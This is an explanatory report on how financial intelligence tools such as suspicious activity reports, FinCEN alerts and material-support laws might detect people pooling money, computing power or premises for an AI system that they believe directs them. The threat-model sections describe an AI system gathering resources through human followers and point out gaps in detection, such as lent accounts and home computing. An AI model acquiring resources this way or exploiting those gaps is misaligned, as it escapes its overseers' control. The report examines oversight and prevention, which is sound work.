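# Financial Intelligence Signals of Resource Pooling by Ideological Online Movements

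## Financial intelligence and the question of an AI system's following

Financial intelligence is information about money and its movements that public authorities gather and analyse to detect crimes, find suspects and understand how a group sustains itself. Most of the raw material comes from private firms such as banks, money transmitters, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. They keep customer records partly for their own business and partly because the law requires it, and they pass a small share to the state when activity looks suspicious.

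A financial intelligence unit is a national centre that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions and passes on the results, according to the charter of the Egmont Group (2025), the association through which these units cooperate. The unit in the United States is FinCEN (the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network), in Canada FINTRAC, and in Australia AUSTRAC. The Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* places the unit between private firms and law enforcement, and attributes its added value to its analysis. One bank's report on one customer may mean little until someone compares it with reports from other firms.

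Authorities built financial intelligence systems to catch drug traffickers and later used them against terrorists. A newer question is whether these systems would reveal people pooling money or computing power for an AI system before any of them took physical action.

### From drug money to terrorism

The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G-7 countries set up at their 1989 Paris summit, initially to combat money laundering, the practice of making criminal proceeds look lawful. According to FinCEN's timeline *Significant International AML/CFT Events*, FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, within weeks of the 11 September attacks. It added terrorist financing to its main list of forty recommendations in 2003 and issued a ninth Special Recommendation in 2004.

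The older controls could not have caught the September 11 plot. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study by Roth, Greenburg and Wille for the 9/11 Commission, put the plot's cost at 400,000 to 500,000 dollars, of which about 300,000 passed through the hijackers' accounts in the United States. The hijackers opened those accounts in their real names. The study's chapter on banks, *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, points out that their pattern of large deposits followed by many small withdrawals was normal for foreign students. No bank filed a suspicious activity report (the confidential report that a firm must send to the authorities when a transaction suggests a crime), and the staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have.

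Terrorist financing is harder for banks to detect than money laundering. Laundering starts with a crime that yields more cash than the criminal can explain, so a bank that knows its customer can notice the mismatch. Terrorist financing often starts with lawful money, such as a salary or a gift, and the crime comes at the end, so the bank statement may show nothing unusual. The 9/11 Commission staff therefore argued that banks hold the information needed to find launderers, while governments, with their informants and surveillance, are more likely to hold the information needed to recognise terrorists. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, spent two years with government investigators trying to draw up a financial profile of a terrorist operative and concluded that it could not be done.

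Banks have had two decades to improve since then, so this evidence should not settle the matter alone. But the US Treasury's *2026 National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) still reports that cheap, self-funded attacks limit what financial institutions can spot and report beforehand. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) also found weaknesses beyond the banks, with major or structural deficiencies in how 69% of the jurisdictions assessed investigate, prosecute and convict in terrorist financing cases.

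### One donation and the records it leaves

Suppose a supporter gives 40 dollars by card to an online campaign, and the organiser later spends the combined gifts on a computer server. FATF's *Crowdfunding for Terrorism Financing* (2023) explains that donation platforms generally do not hold the money. They connect the donor with the organiser and leave the transfer to a payment processor, which gets the donor's bank to approve the payment and then settles it to the organiser's account. The organiser's account is a collecting account, meaning a bank account, campaign page or wallet that receives many small contributions.

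In a typical case the records divide roughly as follows.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's bank | The donor's identity, income and habits; a payment of 40 dollars to a platform or processor | The cause, and everyone else who gave |
| Payment processor | The card, the amount, the time and the campaign's payout account | The donor's motive, and the organiser's later spending |
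| Crowdfunding platform | The appeal, the organiser, the list of gifts and any comments | The donor's wider finances, and the money after payout |
| Recipient's bank | The organiser's identity, incoming payouts, outgoing transfers and purchases | The individual donors, where the processor pays in lump sums |
| Cryptocurrency exchange, if the gift takes that route | The customer who buys or sells the currency, and the address at the other end of a transfer | The owner of that address, unless another source supplies it |
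| Seller of the server | The goods, the price, the buyer and the delivery address | The origin of the buyer's money |

The cryptocurrency route replaces the card payment. A donor buys cryptocurrency through an exchange and sends it to the campaign's wallet. The organiser either holds it or later converts it to ordinary money through an exchange. A donor who already owns cryptocurrency skips the first exchange, so one of the records in the table is never created.

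No one in this chain sees all of it. FATF says that crowdfunding's weaknesses include the split of customer and transaction information between platforms and payment firms, and uncertainty over which firm is responsible for checking. A financial intelligence unit can in principle combine the information, but it needs a reason to look, and a 40-dollar gift is unlikely to provide one. Five hundred such gifts total 20,000 dollars, which is unremarkable for a school roof or a medical appeal but is twice what the 9/11 Commission staff estimated that al-Qaeda spent on bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

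### Raising, storing, moving and spending

Investigators divide the life of such money into stages, because a group that stays invisible at one may be conspicuous at another.

Fundraising is the most public of these activities. An appeal has to reach potential donors, so it leaves web pages, posts and payment instructions, as well as a stream of payments from otherwise unconnected people. Donations are only one source of income. FATF lists membership fees, concerts, online sales of music and merchandise, and income from online content among the funding sources for racially motivated extremist groups.

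Stored money generates few events to notice, and cash, unlike a bank balance, has no named holder. FATF reports that the Islamic State (ISIS) buried part of its reserves in Iraq and Syria and dug them up later when other income ran short.

Moving money through regulated firms creates a record at both ends, and a transfer abroad usually involves more firms. The US Treasury describes the case of Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, a Virginia man sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2025. He raised funds for ISIS through social media accounts, received electronic transfers, drove hundreds of miles to collect other donations in person, and converted the money into digital assets. He sent more than $185,000 worth of these assets to Türkiye, and smugglers carried the money from there to ISIS members in Syria. His fundraising left social media posts, the electronic transfers left payment records, and the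 conversion left entries on a public ledger, but the cash he collected in person left much less of a record.

A group's spending sometimes reveals its purpose. The extremist groups that FATF describes typically spend money on training, web hosting, propaganda and travel. An attack itself may cost very little. The Treasury cites a report that the Islamic State's branch in Central Asia sent at least 2,000 dollars in digital assets to the men who attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in 2024, and lone attackers often use a vehicle or a knife that they already own. FATF observes that such cases often have few or no red flags (published patterns of behaviour that should prompt a firm to look more closely), and that most of the useful financial information emerges from the police investigation afterwards.

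Unlike a lone attacker, a group that pools money has to raise it before spending it. Raising money involves many people, so there is more activity to observe. But the eventual use of the money is also least certain at this stage, and the organiser may not have decided on one.

### Movements, extremists and terrorist groups

An ideological movement is a loose body of people who share convictions about how the world should be and act on them together. Examples include religious revivals and campaigns against slavery, for animal welfare and for national independence. A movement is extremist when a substantial part of it promotes hatred or defends violence in the cause's name. The boundary between extremist and other movements is blurred, and it is often hard to tell where a group begins and ends. FATF, for example, describes the racially motivated scene as an overlapping mix of individuals and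 groups that do not form a coherent movement.

"Terrorist group" is a much narrower category because it is defined by acts, and even repellent opinions are not part of the definition. Under FATF's glossary, a terrorist organisation is a group of terrorists that commits or attempts terrorist acts, takes part in them as an accomplice, directs others to commit them, or knowingly contributes to them. Terrorist acts include offences under a list of treaties that cover hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing and other crimes. They also include any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government.

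Most movements that pool money do so lawfully. FATF cites a figure of more than six million crowdfunding campaigns in 2022 and considers the vast majority of crowdfunding legitimate. Some extremist fundraising is also lawful. FATF notes that if a government has not formally listed a group as terrorist, the group's financial activity is generally not unlawful unless it connects directly to a violent attack, and that such groups raise money quite openly. Some of the money goes on legal fees, political campaigns and protests, which the law may protect. AUSTRAC's *Terrorism financing update 2026* (2026) likewise reports that people in Australia raise funds for violent extremists to cover legal expenses and other lawful costs.

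Payment records alone do little to distinguish lawful activity from unlawful activity. The 9/11 Commission staff gave the example of an Islamic organisation that gathers small donations and wires a large sum every month to a war zone. The bank would see the same transactions whether the money funded fighters or fed civilians. The Benevolence International Foundation, an Illinois charity, took in more than 15 million dollars between 1995 and 2000. The US government listed it as a supporter of terrorism in 2002, but the staff still called it an open question whether the charity had actually funded al-Qaeda.

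The staff also warned that banks without a good indicator might fall back on religion or ethnicity, which would be unfair to customers and would find hardly any terrorists. A bank that treated unusual beliefs about AI as grounds for suspicion would make the same error.

### The case to be tested

The case concerns a following, meaning people whose shared attachment to an AI system shapes what they do and give. They contribute money, computing power, premises, or the use of their accounts to something they believe the system directs or benefits from. This is resource pooling, rather than many people each spending on a private enthusiasm, because the contributions come under common control. Nobody has yet taken physical action, meaning an attack on people or property, a break-in, or the seizure or defence of equipment by force. Buying a server or renting a warehouse does not count as physical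 action and belongs to the stage under examination.

The definition depends on what followers believe, whether or not they are right. The AI system might be choosing how to spend the money, a human organiser might be making the choices and attributing them to the system, or the whole appeal might be a swindle. All three would look alike to the donor's bank. In each case, a person or company, called the custodian here, would legally or technically control the assets. Investigators would have to start with the custodian, because FATF's glossary defines a terrorist as a natural person, which an AI system is not.

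Customers who pay an AI company for a subscription and investors who expect a return do not meet the definition. A fan club that collects money for server costs does, which is uncomfortable but unavoidable. Most followings that met the definition would probably be harmless, and the test is whether the records could be used to identify a harmful one.

Money is the only one of the four kinds of contribution that is itself a payment. Lending a home computer's spare capacity involves no bank transfer, though it may raise the lender's electricity bill. Rented computing power leaves an invoice, and premises usually come with a lease or mortgage in somebody's name. A lent account produces full records, but in the lender's name rather than the user's, and FATF finds that small terrorist cells are harder to detect when their money runs through the accounts of relatives and friends. Financial intelligence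 would therefore detect this kind of following unevenly, and perhaps least well where the contribution mattered most to an AI system.

The period before physical action matters for prevention because authorities can still ask questions, watch an account or warn a platform before anyone is hurt, and a follower who has given 40 dollars can still walk away. Authorities could try to cut off a group's funds, but Roth and colleagues judged this essentially impossible to do completely in al-Qaeda's case. It would also be hard to justify against a following that had broken no law. Authorities could also trace payments to find people and the links between them, an approach that Roth and colleagues judged far more favourably.

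The best illustration of what bank records can and cannot do dates from August 2001. The US government already had reason to believe that two of the later 9/11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks. On 27 August, al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets for the flight they later hijacked. The 9/11 Commission staff concluded that investigators could have found the two men, and perhaps others on the same flight, if they had learned of the accounts and obtained the records quickly enough. The records could have helped locate suspects who had already been named, but they were useless for identifying new ones. Intelligence agencies may have no name to start from when the subject is an AI system's following. Either someone outside the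 financial system would have to raise the alarm, or the pooling of resources would have to look different from that of a charity, a church or a volunteer software project.

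## How suspicious activity reports are made and used

A suspicious activity report (SAR) lets an American bank alert the authorities to a customer whom no investigator has asked about. The Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has since amended several times, requires banks to file these reports. Suppose the server in the earlier example, for which the organiser has collected five hundred gifts of 40 dollars, is for an AI system with a devoted following. Before an FBI agent could read a report on the organiser's account, the bank's software or staff would have to flag the account, an employee would have to find it suspicious, and someone in government would have to pick the report out of a database that grows by millions of entries a year. Most accounts like this one would probably go unreported because the employee would not find them suspicious.

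### From customer profile to report

The process begins when a customer opens an account and the bank verifies the customer's identity and tries to understand what the account is for. This information gives the bank a baseline for the customer's typical deposits, withdrawals and other activity, according to *Violent Extremism* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

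If the organiser uses a company to hold the money, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN proposed changes to this duty in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the proposal would specify what a bank must learn about each owner and confirm that it may ask for more. The bank would not have to repeat the check each time the same company opened another account. FinCEN ended its requirements for US companies to report their owners to it in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). An investigator looking for the custodian of an AI system's money may therefore have to start with the bank.

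Once the account is open, software monitors it for activity that departs from the baseline or matches a pattern the bank has chosen to look for, such as large deposits that leave within days. Compliance staff also raise cases themselves, sometimes after reading the news or hearing from the police. The organiser's account might well trigger an alert, because payouts from a crowdfunding processor would be new for this customer. But an alert only leads a bank analyst to look more closely.

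The analyst then has to apply a legal test. Under the federal regulation, which eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* gives as it stood in August 2026, a bank must report activity that involves or adds up to at least 5,000 dollars if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the purpose of the transaction is to disguise such money in order to break a federal law or avoid a reporting requirement.
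- The customer has designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort that this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

A 40-dollar gift is far below the reporting threshold at the donor's bank. At the organiser's bank, the gifts add up to 20,000 dollars, which is enough to require a report if they also look suspicious. Only the last test for suspicion has much chance of catching this account, and the organiser has a reasonable explanation, since supporters are paying for a server. An analyst who finds the campaign page will probably close the case. The regulation does not treat an odd cause as suspicious in itself. A bank may also report voluntarily where the rule does not require it, but only if it believes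 the transaction is relevant to a possible violation of the law.

If the analyst decides to report, the bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that might justify a SAR. If it had not identified a suspect when it detected those facts, it may take another 30 days to look for one, for a maximum of 60. For a violation that needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. Because the deadline depends on when the bank notices the activity, a report may come long after the activity began. A bank that took three months to see a pattern would have until the end of the fourth month to report it, or the fifth if it had no suspect.

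The report is confidential, so the bank may not tell the customer about it and must refuse to produce it even under a subpoena in a private lawsuit. The bank keeps a copy and the supporting documents for five years, and it must give those documents to law enforcement agencies on request. Federal law shields the bank from liability for filing, but failing to file can be expensive. FinCEN imposed more than 1.3 billion dollars in civil penalties for all kinds of Bank Secrecy Act violations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. A bank therefore risks more by missing a report than by filing a needless one, which probably adds many reports of little value to the database.

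### From FinCEN's database to the FBI

Banks send their SARs to FinCEN, which stores them and gives other agencies direct access. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could use FinCEN's search tool, and their staff ran more than 2.5 million searches. Federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran another 61 million. FinCEN supplied about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other customers that year. An investigator is therefore much more likely to find a typical SAR by searching for a name than through a FinCEN analyst's work.

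Some officials read SARs without a name in mind. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service leads SAR review teams, which generally operate in all 94 federal judicial districts and look for patterns, emerging risks and possible leads. Officials told GAO that connecting the activity in a SAR to a domestic extremist threat usually requires corroboration from other sources. If a team finds a connection, it passes the information to the FBI or to a Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-led unit that includes state and local officers. Analysts in the FBI's Strategic Engagement Unit also review the data and refer potential threats to field offices.

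The field office then decides whether to investigate. FBI officials told GAO that they can open a domestic terrorism case only if the conduct involves a threat or use of violence that violates federal law and is intended to intimidate or coerce for political or social ends. If there is evidence of an underlying crime, agents can subpoena the bank for account records that go beyond the SAR. A following that had only raised money would not meet these criteria, so a report on its organiser would normally go no further as a terrorism matter. The report would stay in the database, however, and agents could find it if a follower later made a threat and they searched for people connected to him.

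Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, also lets law enforcement agencies ask thousands of financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named person. As with the September 11 hijackers' bank records, the authorities need a name first, and the agency must already have credible evidence that gives it reasonable grounds to suspect that person of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests, only 58 of which concerned terrorism. The requests covered 6,883 subjects, and institutions returned 64,259 matches.

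Canada's system differs in ways that would affect a small collection. Its Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act sets no minimum amount for a suspicious transaction report, and Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database themselves. FINTRAC's analysts decide what to disclose to the police and may disclose only what meets a legal test. This gives lawful followings more privacy but leaves fewer people able to notice a harmful one. When donors live in several countries, the national units have to ask one another for help. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 539. It also received 888 disclosures it had not requested.

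### What banks may tell one another

The organiser's bank cannot see what the followers do with their money at other banks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly addresses this by letting financial institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, with protection from lawsuits. Participation is voluntary, and institutions must register with FinCEN first. One community bank told GAO that it had used the process when it suspected domestic extremist financing. It contacted other institutions to learn more about the account activity and then passed information to federal law enforcement.

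Banks seldom use section 314(b), the information-sharing provision, against terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, and more than 65,000 SARs that year, about 1.4% of the total, mentioned sharing information under it. FinCEN counted only slightly more than 80 of those SARs as terrorism-related.

On 12 June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance to encourage banks to share more information. The Treasury Department announced that banks may share information about suspected fraud as well as laundering and terrorist financing, and gave examples, including surveillance video, IP addresses and signs that several accounts have the same identifying details. The guidance mainly added explicit coverage of fraud. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* explains that a bank that suspects fraud no longer has to wonder whether it must first find someone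 laundering the proceeds. Banks still cannot share a SAR or reveal that one exists, and they may not use what they learn for unrelated purposes.

Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that it gives banks much of the clarity they had wanted. Daniel Stipano, who spent more than 30 years at the federal agency that supervises national banks, called it largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position. He also pointed out that the statute's protection covers suspected laundering and terrorist financing rather than fraud itself, and that no court has ruled on FinCEN's broader reading. A later administration could rewrite the guidance.

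The change would help most with an AI system's following if the whole appeal for donations were a fraud. Banks could then compare accounts that a fraudster had opened in several names and warn one another before more donors paid. If sincere followers were pooling their money lawfully, no bank would have the suspicion of crime that section 314(b) requires, so each would continue to see only its own customers.

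### How a red-flag list steers reports

FinCEN helps banks decide what looks suspicious by publishing alerts that describe a threat, list red flags and give a search term to include in any resulting SAR. Banks then adjust their software and train their staff to look for the pattern, and investigators can use the term to retrieve the reports banks file in response. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN (2026) asked banks to write "FIN-2026-IRANAIR" in a set field and in the narrative of reports about Iranian commercial aviation.

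A second alert, on 15 October 2026, concerned Iranian abuse of religious charities. Its search term is "FIN-2026-IRANCHARITYABUSE". The alert focuses on *khums*, the Shi'a Muslim practice of giving a fifth of surplus annual income to religious institutions. According to the National Law Review, FinCEN acknowledges that the practice is important to these communities but warns that some collectors act for ayatollahs with ties to the Iranian regime. In 2024, two defendants pleaded guilty to collecting tens of thousands of dollars, some of it khums, for transfer to Iran. They recruited associates to carry the cash abroad in amounts under 10,000 dollars, and once used a group of 25 pilgrims travelling to Iraq.

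The four red flags appear in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iranian Regime’s Abuse Of Religious Charity Networks*, which reprints the official announcement. A lawful religious collection could trigger all four to some degree.

| Red flag | How a lawful religious collection might trigger it |
|---|---|
| A charity asks for donations but does not appear to provide charitable services, or openly supports the Iranian regime or its terrorist proxies | A congregation saving for a new building may have no services to show for the money yet. Open support for the regime is a much narrower sign. |
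| A charity receives large donations from an unknown source over a short period, then sends significant wires or cheques to other charities | A mosque collects for earthquake victims, receives a large anonymous gift and forwards everything to a relief organisation. |
| A charity or its staff appear to be evading reporting or record-keeping requirements | Weekly cash collections may happen to fall just below the 10,000-dollar reporting threshold. Cancelling a deposit after hearing that the bank will report it is harder to explain. |
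| A customer receives transfers from a charity with no clear business relationship, then withdraws the money in cash or sends it on | A family receives a hardship grant and withdraws it for rent, or sends part of it to relatives. |

FinCEN tells banks to weigh all the circumstances, including the customer's history and whether several flags appear together. It also refers them to the FAQs on SARs that federal agencies published in October 2025, which confirm that a cash transaction near the reporting threshold does not by itself require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer intended to evade reporting. FinCEN adds that legitimate charities should keep their access to banking, and the National Law Review's commentary advises banks to train staff without profiling whole faith communities.

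These cautions are sensible, but they leave much to the judgment of an analyst who may know little about the religion. The most informative items on the list are open support for the regime and deliberate evasion of cash reporting. The bank would find the support in public statements rather than payment data, and would usually infer the evasion from behaviour at the counter. Patterns of money coming in and going out are much less distinctive.

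An AI system's following might produce the same patterns, with many gifts arriving quickly and one large payment going to a computing supplier. But banks would have no list of warning signs for such a following and no search term to include in their reports. FinCEN published 12 advisories, alerts, notices and trend analyses in fiscal 2025, mostly about cartels, fraud, money laundering and foreign terrorist groups. None was specifically about domestic extremism, and the one most directly about AI covered fraudsters who use deepfakes. If four banks each reported a different member of the same following, an analyst would need some reason other than a shared search term to connect the reports.

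FinCEN could publish such a list fairly quickly if it saw a need. It issued the charity alert less than two months after the Treasury launched its current campaign against Iran's finances. But a list for AI followings would produce more reports on both harmful and harmless groups, and the harmless groups would probably far outnumber the harmful ones.

### What GAO found about domestic extremists in 2023

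In its 2023 study, GAO examined how well the system detects extremists within the United States. Between March 2022 and September 2023, its staff held two discussion groups with representatives of four national or international financial firms and seven community banks, and another with five payment processors. They also interviewed two large social media companies, eight researchers, three academics and industry officials, members of three interagency task forces, and officials from the Treasury, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center. The sample was not representative of American finance. The participants came through trade associations and already knew the subject, so they were if anything better informed than the average bank.

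Even so, the financial institutions said they typically learned of a customer's extremist activities only after a violent attack, since attackers mostly spend small amounts of their own lawful money. Some institutions said that unless a customer expressed terrorist sentiment or violent intent, they would have little way of knowing what a transaction was for. The payment processors said they could not see the details of the underlying purchases, which were usually lawful anyway. Two institutions said that as soon as they hear of an attack, they assign a team to find out whether the attacker is a customer, and notify law enforcement if appropriate.

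The banks had mostly dealt with people acting alone, and officials told GAO that domestic attackers rarely ask others for money. Pooled money leaves more records, but banks would find it just as hard to tell what the money is for.

GAO also examined a booklet that the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI and Homeland Security published to help police and the public recognise someone preparing for violence. Only two of the 42 indicators in the 2021 edition dealt specifically with finance. One was disposing of personal assets in an unusual way, such as selling them suddenly. The other was sending unexplained money or equipment to violent extremists or receiving it from them. The first could describe a follower who empties a savings account for an AI system, but it could equally describe someone who joins a monastery or pays for a relative's surgery. A bank can apply the second only if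 it already knows who the violent extremists are.

FinCEN, the agency with the most data on suspicious transactions, did not help write these indicators. The updates went through the intelligence agencies, which consulted the Treasury's intelligence office but not FinCEN. Officials at the Counterterrorism Center told GAO that the booklet was not an intelligence product and that their contacts could have sought outside expertise. GAO recommended that the process for future editions make clear that the Treasury can and should seek FinCEN's advice.

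Financial charges against domestic extremists were rare. At GAO's request, the Justice Department searched its case records from 2011 to 2022 for domestic terrorism-related prosecutions that included charges under any of eight financial crime statutes. The search found 18 defendants, all in fiscal years 2011 to 2019. Ten cases included tax violations, ten included mail fraud, six included bank fraud, and six included wire fraud, with some cases including more than one of these. A New York man convicted in 2013 had tried to defraud the Internal Revenue Service of $36 million. Another man, convicted in South Carolina in 2019, committed tax and wire fraud in a scheme whose victims included elderly people.

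These charges reveal little about how extremists paid for violence. Most were for cheating the tax authorities or defrauding other victims, and task force officials told GAO that it was difficult to link fraud to extremist activity. Justice Department officials said there were few cases because much of what domestic extremists do with money is legal or constitutionally protected. Investigators can still learn a lot from lawful spending. FBI agents said they use the reports to find connections between people and to look for payments for weapons, bomb parts or travel to tactical training camps.

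### What has changed since

The follow-up to GAO's recommendation has been modest. In May 2024 the Counterterrorism Center's parent agency told GAO that the Center would consult the Treasury, the FBI and Homeland Security and draw up an action plan. Domestic extremism has become a higher political priority, and a presidential memorandum of September 2025 ordered closer scrutiny of the funding behind domestic political violence.

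The rules for banks' own programmes may change more substantially. In 2021, FinCEN named domestic and foreign terrorist financing among eight national priorities, but when GAO did its study, banks were still waiting for a regulation on how to incorporate them. Under a new proposal FinCEN issued in April 2026, banks would have to take account of the priorities where appropriate and give more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

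Another aim is to stop examiners from substituting their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, under which it would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster still described these rules as proposals in late October 2026. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, banks will have 12 months to prepare, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, and the separate rules on SARs and cash reports will stay the same.

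A personal account with 20,000 dollars in small gifts would probably count as low risk, so under the new rules a bank could justify giving it less time. The bank might instead give it more, because analysts who no longer had to document trivial cases could look harder at unusual ones. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have significantly lowered the threshold for recording who sends and receives money across US borders, and extended the requirement to cryptocurrency.

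### Whether the reports are useful

Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are required whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed 10,000 dollars in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. Some official statistics combine the two and so greatly overstate how many reports are based on suspicion. An online following that collected money by card would generate no currency transaction reports.

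The best evidence that SARs are useful comes from the agencies that use them. In fiscal 2025, Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94% of their cases, and the main subject already appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases they opened. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to such reports that year. Of the roughly 1,400 users who answered FinCEN's satisfaction survey, 91% considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, and 86% said it had helped them open a new investigation or examination.

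These figures do not measure how often a report provides the first warning. Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one case in ten. In most of the others, the investigators already had a suspect and then found reports about that person, which can still reveal accounts and associates they did not know about. Because tax investigators deal with financial crime, their success rate probably overstates how useful SARs would be in an inquiry into a movement.

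Terrorism cases depend less on these reports. In fiscal 2025, 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to SARs or cash reports, compared with 38.8% of investigations in its complex financial crime programme. The terrorism investigations involved 636 SARs on 279 people, or about one SAR for every 7,500 that firms filed that year. FinCEN published no corresponding figure for domestic terrorism, the category most likely to cover violent American followers of an AI system.

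The satisfaction survey's percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10% of recipients answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022, and that FinCEN had not checked whether those who answered differed from those who did not. People who find a database useful may be more willing to answer a survey about it. FinCEN has since redesigned the survey and now warns that low response rates may limit the value of the results.

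No one can calculate what the 4.8 million reports achieve overall. Federal agencies track the results of their own cases, but GAO found no comprehensive government-wide data on convictions and other outcomes of illicit finance investigations. It recommended that the Justice Department develop a way to produce this data. A task force programme in the department began building a unified database, but the department shut the programme down in 2025 and divided its functions among other offices. The recommendation was still open in 2026.

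On this evidence, SARs are considerably more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding a new one. If the organiser's bank did file a report, the report would most likely sit in the database until an agent had some other reason to search for the organiser's name. It could then lead the agent to the payment processor and, through the processor's records, to the donors.

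## The legal grounds for acting on a movement's money

A payment record or a report about the organiser's account can lead to a freeze, a seizure, an investigation or a charge only if someone has a legal ground for acting. If a government has designated the recipient as terrorist, banks must block its money as soon as they match the name to the list. If investigators suspect a particular crime, they can demand records and ask a court to let them seize assets. A company can also act alone by closing an account or removing a campaign that breaks its terms of service.

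Private companies have the most freedom to act on a movement's money, because the First Amendment restricts the US government, not private firms. Banks, payment processors and crowdfunding platforms often react to the mere perception of terrorist-financing risk, according to Mondaq's *Precedent-Setting, Antifa-Related Foreign Terrorist Designations Amplify Risks For U.S. Tax-Exempt Organizations*. A movement that has broken no law could therefore lose its account.

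### Supporting a group and supporting a crime

American law has two main offences of material support for terrorism. Material support means money and almost any other property or service, including lodging, training and equipment, so it covers paying for a group's server as well as sending it cash.

18 U.S.C. 2339B makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, meaning a foreign group that the Secretary of State has listed. The donor must know that the group is listed or that it engages in terrorism, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the donor wanted to fund violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the law even against people who wanted to teach listed groups how to pursue their aims peacefully, partly because such help can free a group's other resources for violence. A donor who knows that a group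 is listed therefore commits a crime by sending it 40 dollars for its electricity bill, even if the group spends all the money on that bill.

18 U.S.C. 2339A makes it a crime to provide support knowing or intending that it will help someone prepare or carry out any of many specified offences, including bombings, the killing of federal officials and some attacks on computers. The recipient does not have to be on any list, or even be a group, so an American who funds another American's bomb plot can be guilty. But prosecutors must prove what the donor knew or intended. A card payment does not show this, so they would usually need messages or a witness.

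Purely domestic groups fall outside 2339B because the Secretary of State can list only foreign organisations. US law defines domestic terrorism, which HS Today's *The Challenges of Linking Financial Transactions to DVE Activity* summarises as criminal acts within the country that endanger human life and appear intended to coerce civilians or influence the government. But the definition does not create a list of banned groups or a separate offence. On 22 September 2025, President Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, as a domestic terrorist organisation, but the order did not make it a crime under 2339B to give money to an American antifa group. In Defiance.News, a newsletter hostile to the administration, a former senior Homeland Security official argues in *Trump plots a "workaround" to use terror powers against his foes* that prosecutors still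 have to find some other offence, such as fraud or money laundering.

The legal position changes when a movement has foreign connections. On 13 November 2025 the State Department listed one German, one mainly Italian and two Greek groups as foreign terrorist organisations because of alleged ties to antifa. An American who knowingly funds any of them now risks prosecution. Mondaq warns that even ordinary joint work, such as a shared protest, could count as material support if the partner is affiliated with a listed group. The "workaround" in the former official's title refers to these listings. He says that only the German group identifies with antifa, and that no clear evidence links any of the four to activists in the United States. Prosecutors would still have to show support for a listed group, because sharing its ideology is not a crime.

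The Treasury can also block the assets of an American organisation that supports foreign terrorists, as it did with the Benevolence International Foundation in 2002, but this power too depends on a foreign threat.

### Countries that can list domestic groups

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary may ban any group, British or foreign, that she believes commits, prepares for or promotes terrorism. The government banned National Action, a British neo-Nazi group, in December 2016. The Act makes it an offence to give money with reasonable cause to suspect that someone may use it for terrorism. For this offence, terrorism includes anything done for a banned group's benefit, so paying for National Action's website could be a crime.

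The British definition of terrorism is also broad, covering violence, serious property damage and serious disruption of electronic systems when the aim is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause by influencing the government or intimidating the public. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action, a British group that had sabotaged arms companies' premises and damaged military aircraft. Civil liberties groups objected that ministers were treating property damage as terrorism, and one of the group's founders challenged the ban in court.

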